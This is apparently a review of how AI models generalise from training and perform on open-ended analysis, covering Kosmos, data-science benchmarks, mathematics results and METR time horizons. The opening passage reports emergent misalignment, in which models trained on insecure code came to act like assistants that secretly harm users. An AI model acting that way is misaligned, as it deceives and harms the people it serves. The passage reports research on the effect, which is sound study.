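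Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model was influenced by the apparent intent behind the answers. On this account, it learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, and then acted that way in other conversations.

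The effect is stronger when a question resembles the training data in format, for example when the model must answer in Python code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the resulting behaviour as broad but varying from question to question. The behaviour was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, which suggests that more capable models generalise more broadly from narrow data.

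These results are compatible with the poor transfer from mathematics to law. A change in manner can affect more conversations than a new skill can, since an assistant can be hostile in any conversation but algebra is useful in only some. The experiments also give no sign that the models became more capable or started pursuing goals of their own. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. The experiments do show that a developer who trains a model on one narrow task can't assume the training will affect only that task.

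### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

Most studies of transfer test models on questions that have a correct answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended requests, and varied the training questions and the scoring method separately. Some copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, received a reward when a checker found the final answer correct. Others received a score from a *reward model*, a program trained on human preferences to rate whole answers without a correct answer to compare them with. Each copy trained on 5,000 questions or requests. The last two columns of the table show how often a language model acting as judge preferred the copy's answer to a reference model's on two sets of open-ended requests.

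| Training questions | Scored by | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

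Training on checkable mathematics greatly improved open-ended answers, although part of that gain may again come from teaching a pretrained model to answer properly. Training on chat requests improved open-ended answers far more, and it improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer was therefore much stronger from open-ended requests to checkable problems than the reverse.

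Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, another model, was trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, all scored by a checker, but reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Using a reward model on mathematics problems didn't help much either, probably because good answers to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are correct. When chat requests were used instead, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8 after 1,000 requests to 61.2 after 5,000, with no sign of levelling off. The larger set also came with more training steps, which may explain part of the gain.

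The chat-trained copy might have scored higher only because the reward model and the judge favored the same kinds of answers. To check this, Yin and colleagues had a second judge, from a different company, score some of the answers again. Its scores were lower overall, but it still gave the chat-trained copy a higher score than the mathematics-trained one on AlpacaEval 2, 21.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained copy's advantage on Arena-Hard also remained after a correction for length and formatting.

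The copies in this experiment answered without reasoning at length first. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) examined models that do reason first, and found that those trained mainly on mathematics were worse at open-ended conversation than ordinary chat models. Training a model to reason before answering chat requests, with a reward model scoring its answers, raised chat scores by 3 to 7 points over standard training from human preferences. Scores for creative writing and general knowledge rose by 1 to 3 points.

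Developers can combine the two kinds of training. Yin and colleagues trained a copy of the model on mathematics with a checker and then on chat with a reward model. It scored 83.2 in mathematics and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than after either kind of training alone. Its AlpacaEval score of 48.8 was lower than after chat training alone.

Good chat replies are still only limited evidence of good analysis. The judge in these tests decides which reply looks better, which is easier than deciding whether a conclusion is true or worth acting on, and Yin and colleagues did not test long tasks with tools. Their results suggest that a developer who wants better open-ended work needs a way to score it. This is fairly easy for chat, because people can pick the better of two replies and a reward model can learn from many such choices. To choose between two explanations of why a grocery chain's sales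 fell, someone would have to check both against the data, and might have to wait months to see whether acting on one of them brought customers back.

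## Data-analysis agents: running the analysis and interpreting it

Several companies and laboratories now build agents specifically to analyse data, and scientists have checked some of the results. The best documented is Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to twelve hours without further instructions.

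### How Kosmos works

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a run as follows:

1. A scientist supplies an objective and a dataset, preferably one that is already clean and clearly labelled.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Some agents write and run analysis code, while others search for scientific papers and read them.
3. Summaries of the results go into a shared record, which the developers call a world model.
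4. Kosmos uses the record to propose the next tasks, and the cycle repeats.
5. When Kosmos judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a piece of code or a paper.

In an average run, the system executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Earlier agents became incoherent after too many steps, and the shared record is meant to prevent this.

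In one run, Kosmos analysed data on gene activity in the brains of mice of different ages to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where some of the damage in Alzheimer's disease first appears, are so vulnerable to ageing. It found that a gene called *Atp10a* was more active in these neurons than in hardier ones, and that its activity fell with age. The gene makes a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fatty molecules on the inner side of a cell's membrane. Kosmos checked whether related genes made up for the fall and found that nine of them had also become less active. One of these molecules prompts immune cells to eat a cell when it reaches the cell's outer surface. Kosmos therefore proposed that ageing neurons attract the immune cells that remove them, and it found more activity in the relevant immune-cell genes. The scientists later saw the same pattern in another group's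 data, although the effects were smaller.

Kosmos chose its own intermediate questions, and looked at flippases without being told to, but a scientist had chosen the main question. Scientists specified more in other runs, such as a study of heart scarring for which they also named the statistical software Kosmos should use.

### How often Kosmos was right

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The paper publishes only percentages, so the counts in the table are calculated from them, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the counts.

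| Basis of the statement | Upheld | Implied count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Scientific literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Interpretation of results | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

If Kosmos were as accurate at interpretation as at analysis, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the statements as independent, and several statements in one report may depend on the same analysis. The sample also contains only 19 interpretations, from three reports that the developers considered representative. The gap is therefore suggestive, and a larger sample could shrink it considerably.

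The developers explain that Kosmos tends to "conflate statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones". Chance alone would rarely produce a statistically significant pattern, but the pattern can still be tiny or uninteresting. Kosmos made a similar mistake in a run on the wiring of neurons in five species. It rescaled the measurements so that they fell on almost the same curve, which suggested a common principle. A strict statistical test then found differences between the species, and Kosmos wrongly concluded that the distributions were not alike. With enough data, such a test can detect differences too small to matter. The accuracy figures also don't show whether Kosmos chose analyses worth running, as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge.

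"Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery" gives two estimates of how much work a run does. The first, 4.1 months, assumes that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete an analysis, and works 174 hours a month. Reading makes up more than half of the total for an average run. A scientist with the same question would probably not read 1,500 papers, so this estimate measures how much Kosmos did rather than how much time it saved. The second, 6.14 months, is the average of seven research groups' estimates of how long the findings would have taken them. It is closer to what a user wants to know, but the groups collaborated on the project and their answers varied widely. It also leaves out the time needed to check the results. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims, and an expert has to find the roughly five that would be wrong at the overall error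 rate.

The developers organised this evaluation themselves. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, made an independent check of three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer. They compared each claimed relationship with the results for randomly chosen genes:

- Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-damage genes would respond more strongly to radiation. Across four types of cell the correlation was slightly negative, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong.
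- It proposed a 12-gene score for predicting the return of prostate cancer. The score beat about 98% of random scores on one measure but was unremarkable on another.
- It proposed two genes that would predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than many random genes. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched.

Nusrat and Nusrat call the CDO1 result well supported, but it needs a test on new data before anyone relies on it. The check used the same data that Kosmos had already searched, and 0.39% of the 10,000 random genes is 39 genes. A search through thousands of genes will find some strong correlations by chance.

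### Tests in which people choose the analysis

Agents now do well on short analyses with a stated question. BixBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 205 questions based on 61 real analyses in biology. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) reports that its agent was about 88% accurate in three of the benchmark's fields. *Speak to a Protein* (2025) reports that the leading score was 88.7% on a set of 50 BixBench questions that experts had corrected.

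A newer version, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), is much harder because it covers whole studies. It gave agents the raw data, objective and methods from each of 20 published studies and asked them to reproduce the results. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the results closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Across all the models, the average score was 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on larger ones. Results that needed at least three successive analyses had the lowest success rate, 24%. Stronger models have appeared since, but in August 2026 agents were still far from reliable at completing a whole study, even with instructions.

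Koch and colleagues had to prescribe the methods because an agent that chose a different but valid method could produce a different table of results, which the automatic scoring would mark wrong. Open-ended work is generally difficult to test because the more choices an agent has, the harder it is to write down the right answer in advance. As Koch and colleagues point out, their benchmark therefore can't show whether agents know which questions or analyses are worth pursuing.

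Agents can struggle with interpretation even when a task is short and has a definite answer. *EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 decisions that arise in studies of how cells switch genes on and off. The best system succeeded in 45% of its attempts. Agents often found the right files and calculated useful numbers, but failed when a decision required a deeper understanding of the laboratory method behind the data.

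High scores can also exaggerate how much an agent relies on the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment that altered the data in existing biology benchmarks. When the researchers removed the evidence for the official answer, agents running Claude, Anthropic's model, still received 77% of the credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing but often gave the original answer anyway. They also often kept that answer when the researchers reversed the evidence. Harmless changes, such as renaming the genes, had no more effect than running the agent again, so random variation doesn't explain the results. The agents may have relied on what they already knew about biology, which can be sensible in an exam but is dangerous in research, where the data may contradict expectations.

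### Tests in which agents must find the pattern

DiscoveryBench leaves more for the agent to work out. It supplies one or more datasets and a goal, and the agent must state a hypothesis. A language model then compares the hypothesis with the known answer by looking at the circumstances in which it holds, the variables involved and the relationship between them. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites 33.7 out of 100 as the best score in a 2025 comparison.

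*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, which gives the agent an outcome to explain but no more specific question. For example, the agent might receive a table with 60 columns of facts about customers and have to find out what makes them leave. One possible finding is that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the chance of leaving by six percentage points. The data come from simulations in which the researchers planted 351 such effects across 15 datasets. To check a hypothesis, they change the relevant variable in the simulation and measure the effect on the outcome. Unlike in InsightBench, an agent can therefore get credit for a true finding that is missing from the answer key.

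The researchers' own agent did best. After each discovery, it removes the part of the outcome that the discovery explains, so that strong patterns don't hide weaker ones. About 47% of its hypotheses were correct, and it found 51% of the planted effects. Its combined score was 0.49, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative. Most failures occurred when an agent found a relevant variable but got the shape of its effect wrong or applied it to the wrong customers. The scoring was strict about size, requiring estimates to be within 10% of the true effect. Still, a manager who learns that delivery times matter, but not to whom, may spend money on the wrong customers.

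Real data has no planted answer, so *TruthInsightBench* (2026) instead scores how well agents support their claims. Its 40 tasks come from published studies, but the agents see only the data and a neutral goal. A language model judges their work. Agents earned 78% to 81% of the points for an analysis that a reader could trace from the data to the conclusion. They earned only 11% to 16% for testing rival explanations, and 9% to 14% for checking whether a conclusion would hold with a different sample or method. An agent that skips such checks can produce a tidy report on a pattern that isn't real. But all four agents used the same inexpensive model with its extended reasoning switched off, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform.

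Agents look stronger when they can collect more data toward a fixed goal. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), Wen and Liu let agents choose which experiments to run, and mostly gave them results that laboratories had already recorded. In one task, an agent can measure 192 of 2,764 combinations of chemicals and reaction conditions, in four batches. To pass, it must find enough good combinations and write a program that predicts which untested ones will work. The best of ten set-ups passed 72% of its trials, though agents failed the hardest task in 25 of 30 attempts. Some agents predicted well but found few good combinations, and others did the opposite. This is a practical form of the active learning described earlier. The agents have real freedom to choose data, but people decided what counts as a good result and which experiments were available.

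### A thorough search that left out the best ideas

Agents that improve a computer system can also be given a fixed goal and left to choose the method. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) had agents improve a search system for the telecommunications company Nokia. When an engineer reports a network fault, the system searches hundreds of thousands of old records for one about the same problem. The agents' goal was to raise the share of searches in which the first result was correct. They could change how the system represented documents, which examples it learned from and how it trained.

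| System | First result correct |
|---|---|
| One neural network, trained by engineers | 20.0% |
| Several such networks combined | 25.1% |
| Best system found by agents | 34.3% |
| The company's best system | 38.0% |

The agents' best system used a single network and beat the engineers' combination of several. The project took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the company's best system. That comparison favors the agents, because they started with data, code and a scoring method that people had already prepared.

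The company's best system led because it combined several networks, trained on extra generated data, and reordered its first results in a second step. No agent tried any of these ideas, even when its instructions described them. The agents adjusted settings, often rather arbitrarily. For example, they extended training from one pass through the data to two, or raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 word pieces without checking how long the documents were. Min and colleagues conclude that agents are good at deep, narrow searches through possible settings but lack human-like intuition and creativity.

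The set-up may have contributed to this result. Without guidance, the agents adjusted only the most common settings, so the researchers gave agents working alone a list of further options. Those agents then mostly switched between the listed options rather than writing new code. The study also covers only one problem and a few runs, and it did not use the strongest models available. The agents' failure to use ideas in their instructions is harder to excuse, because using those ideas required no originality.

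### Agents that choose their own research question

In all the work described so far, people decided what the research was for. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists what people supplied to several automated research systems, and each system was given at least a topic, a field or a goal. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and its university partners, was among those given the least. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user names an area of machine learning. The system then writes a list of ideas, discards those too similar to published work, runs experiments on the rest, writes a paper and reviews it.

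The researchers tested the system by submitting three papers to a workshop at a major conference, with the organisers' permission. They gave it the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, and picked the most promising results at each stage without editing them. One paper received an average score of 6.33, and the organisers said it would very probably have been accepted if the researchers hadn't withdrawn it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three ordinary papers would have been accepted. The researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Common faults included naive ideas and experiments that didn't test them properly.

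The project's automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models, which suggests that the system will improve. But the reviewer's balanced accuracy at predicting which 2025 conference papers were accepted was 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers did no better in an earlier experiment, so this weakness reflects how hard it is to judge research.

AutoDiscovery, a system from 2025, receives a dataset and no goal. It looks for hypotheses with surprising results, meaning results that greatly change a language model's estimate of what is true. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports that 67% of the discoveries that were surprising by this measure also surprised human experts. Surprise is a reasonable guide to where to look, but a faulty sensor can also produce surprising results. The developers also chose surprise as the system's aim, much as Lenat wrote AM's rules for what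 counted as interesting mathematics.

The most informative experiment on choosing questions is Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), because it reports every run, not just a selection. An agent received long instructions on how to do research but no specific question. It wrote at least 15 candidate questions, checked them for common faults, got criticism from another model and chose one. It then ran the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. All five runs in the final evaluation finished without research advice from people.

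The instructions still set the general area, and Fujimura's 13 earlier trial runs suggest how much this mattered. These are some of the results:

| What the instructions said about the area | What the agent studied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A classical probability problem about shared birthdays |
| Computer science | How a computer should manage temporary storage |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Whether AI agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
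| Any field, with a hint about using open data on societal problems | How to measure industrial chemicals in drinking water |

The models and other instructions also changed between some of these runs, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the area. The clearest comparison is between two successive runs with the same model. When the area was computer science, none of the 15 candidate questions concerned a societal problem. After Fujimura removed the area and added the hint, 14 of 15 did. The agent could choose a question, but a sentence from a person largely determined what kind it chose.

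The five final runs also converged on similar topics, although none could see the others. Four used the same recently released kind of satellite data. This is partly because the instructions called for a new technology with public data, which leaves few options. AI reviewers rated the papers fairly high for correctness but lower for novelty. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they rated the main result as partly predictable from the study's setup. No human expert has yet evaluated the papers, so it is still uncertain whether the questions were worth asking.

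In the first trial run, the agent had no assigned field and no procedure for choosing a question. It considered two ideas, picked the birthday problem and stopped after about 12 minutes, though it had three hours.

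## Tests of hard, long and loosely specified work

An agent that chooses easy questions for itself may still be able to answer a very hard one that someone else supplies. Tests of AI on demanding work often mix up a task's difficulty, length and vagueness. A mathematical conjecture can be stated precisely in one line and still remain unresolved for a century. Typing ten thousand paper invoices into a database takes weeks, but every step is easy. Deciding which of two explanations for falling sales deserves the board's attention may take ten minutes, but the people in the room may not agree on what would make one choice better. A system can do well on one kind of work and badly on another, so each kind needs its own tests.

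### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest tests of difficulty, because an unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to repeat. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's announcement, as reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all of the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt.

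OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as completely solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372, 42% also had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software check each step of a proof. The average result took about three hours of computing and cost, very roughly, $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics.

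Other companies' models were also solving famous problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

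These results refute the view that AI can only repeat analysis that people have already done. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying a great many cases. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. The proofs may still recombine known techniques, but a lot of human mathematics does that too, and the small models in *OMEGA* had mostly failed to combine separate skills.

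All of these problems were still bounded tasks, because people had stated them in advance and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. To prove a hard theorem, a model has to think of intermediate claims worth proving, which takes a kind of judgement, but those claims help prove a theorem that someone put in the prompt. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentions that the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI, which had chosen the problems, for the release, partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work.

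Checking also makes a low success rate tolerable. The model failed on more than nine problems in ten, but those failures wasted little except computing time, because a checker or a careful reader can reject a bad proof. A business analyst who was right one time in eleven, and whose good reports looked just like the bad ones, would be useless. Finding a use for a theorem is a much vaguer task than proving it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expects that some would emerge if mathematicians came to understand the ideas.

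### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models that can prove theorems still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of seven earlier models had failed it, and a family only if at least three of four people had answered the original correctly.

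Each model answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter score, which is the chance of being right every time. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four of its answers, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from c. A model with one wrong answer in six gets 5/15, or a third, so even an occasional slip is expensive. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The table shows five of the models.

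| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

In most question families where a leading model made mistakes, all of its mistakes were on one of the four variants. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and seldom failed the others. So the models usually have the ability that a family tests, but a small change in the question can make them fail.

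About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Longer reasoning helps much less with these than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In another 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for example when the researchers had altered a key condition in a well-known riddle. The biology agents made much the same mistake when they kept giving the published answer after researchers had removed the evidence for it. These errors are more worrying than misread images for anyone who wants AI to analyse data, because an analyst most needs to notice where the data differ from what everyone expects.

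The exam is weaker evidence that people are more reliable. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the best models, and nobody tested whether one person could get a whole family right 16 times. If people's mistakes were random, someone with that accuracy would manage it only about a fifth of the time. Kelly and colleagues also used earlier models to pick the questions, and the models tested may share those models' weaknesses, which would lower their scores. Scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher on the stricter measure than GPT-6 Astra, which came out about ten weeks earlier and scored 83.4%.

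### How METR measures length

Occasional slips do more damage in longer tasks, which offer more chances to go wrong. The best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. Collect tasks that software can score. The original 170 were mostly about programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Others took eight hours or more, such as making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast.
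2. Have skilled people do the tasks, and record how long their successful attempts take.
3. Have AI agents attempt the same tasks.
4. For each agent, fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a person and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. An agent with a horizon of 40 hours does not necessarily run for 40 hours.

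A 50% chance of success is low for most practical purposes. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it completed half the time, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. If b stayed the same, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours and 99% of tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

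The horizon has grown very fast:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first figure is from Kwa and colleagues, and the second is from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to the set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That works out to about a tenfold increase each year.

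The original estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months. At that pace, the 50 minutes of early 2025 would have become about five hours by September 2026. METR changed its set of tasks during the period the table covers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the nearly fiftyfold increase is too large to be mainly a result of that. Kwa and colleagues attributed the earlier growth mostly to models becoming more reliable and better at recovering from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

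### Objections to the time horizon

Critics have questioned whether METR's tasks resemble real work, which usually depends on context that nobody writes down. A programmer who maintains a program remembers its past faults and knows whether her employer prefers a quick repair or a thorough one. METR's original tasks required little such context, because each had to make sense on its own and be scored automatically.

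Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the difference by rating tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks that took people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. In the same data, however, success on the messier half rose about as fast as on the other half and showed no sign of levelling off. This supports METR's account of the trend, although the data end in early 2025 and even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. The low success rate on messier tasks is still a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of anyone's actual job.

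Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar argument from newer data. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their own staff use agents. Naam compares these with horizons estimated from an index of benchmark scores, since METR has not measured every model. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam's benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

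One of the replies that Naam lists is that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible. METR checked that a person could complete each of its original tasks, but nobody does that before giving an agent a job at work. Impossible tasks have a large effect at an 80% threshold. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, the model with a 40-hour horizon would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would drop from eight hours to about 1.6. If 20% were impossible, it would not reach 80% at any length. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, though it would be a coincidence if they explained all of it. Managers would still care about the lower figure, because real instructions include requests that can't be met.

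METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This suggests that the early part of the trend exaggerates how much models improved. The recent part is less affected, because the leading models' horizons had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and METR's assumption holds fairly well for longer tasks.

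The human times are also uncertain, especially for the longest tasks. In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It is expensive to pay several experts to spend a week each on a test question. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time never moved by as much as 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less secure:

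- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and growth has been even faster than METR estimated.

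The time horizon also depends heavily on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. A job that takes a newcomer a 40-hour week might take an insider between two and eight hours. So the trend in the time horizon is much better established than its level.

### Work that experts have to judge

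Long tasks are often vague too, because the goals of a job that takes months usually change along the way. In its November update, METR tried to test models on vague work more directly, using judgement tasks from AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

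Designing a test is open-ended. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring and what counts as measuring it well, and anticipate how a system could score well without the ability being tested. Scoring an argument is narrower, because the argument and the request for a rating are already given, but the rating can't be checked automatically. The models did poorly on both tasks. Their poor results even on the narrower one suggest that clearer instructions alone would not solve the problem.

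The result of zero useful designs depends on how strict the judges were, because a design that nearly passed counts the same as a worthless one. Professional test designers also discard many of their own ideas, so it would help to have the same judges assess a junior researcher's designs without knowing which designs came from AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move to more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

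FrontierScience, a set of expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology, shows a similar gap with a different scoring method. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes its two parts. The first has 100 short-answer questions in the style of the international science olympiads. The second has 60 research tasks, and a language model marks the answers out of ten against a list of points that a scientist wrote in advance. An answer counts as correct if it gets at least seven. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led both parts, with 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks.

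The research tasks are only slightly vaguer than the olympiad questions. One is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye-like molecule affects its structure, stability and colour, and how chemists make the change. The marking list gives a point for explaining why an older method of making the molecule allows little control, and another for explaining a particular feature of how the product responds in a magnetic field. A chemist with the right knowledge would know roughly what the examiner wanted. Like InsightBench's answer keys, the list gives no credit for a different but equally good point.

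The gap between 77% and 25% is hard to interpret. Part of it may come from the threshold, because an answer with six of the ten points counts as a failure. OpenAI also discarded some questions that its own models got right, which lowers the scores. The figures describe models that are a year old and several generations behind. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark leaves out a significant part of research, including how models come up with genuinely new hypotheses.

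ARC-AGI-3 is vague in another way, since its environments come without stated rules or goals. Even in the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%, far higher than models' trouble with judgement tasks would suggest. The difference is that each environment has a definite goal, chosen by its designers and checkable by software, which the model has to discover. A grocery chain's sales data contain no such goal, so two competent managers could look at the same figures and disagree about whether the chain should worry more about falling sales or rising waste.

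Loosely specified tasks are of two kinds. In the first, the instructions leave out a goal or standard that already exists, and the solver can find it by exploring. In the second, no standard exists until someone with good judgement supplies one. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that AI is becoming good at the first kind, at least in small artificial worlds where it can try things and see what happens. METR's test-design task is closer to the second kind, and so is much of Kosmos's interpretation of its results, which was its least accurate work.

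### Whether the gap is closing

The best evidence about trends comes from work whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused training on these subjects, where verifiable rewards are easy to provide. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. This warning fits training experiments by Yin and colleagues, in which practice on checkable mathematics improved open-ended answers, but much less than practice on open-ended requests did.

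METR's new judgement tasks can't yet show a trend. If models from a year ago would also have produced no useful designs, the score would have stayed at zero however much the designs improved. FrontierScience's two figures come from the same model at one point in time, so they show the size of a gap but not whether it is growing or shrinking.

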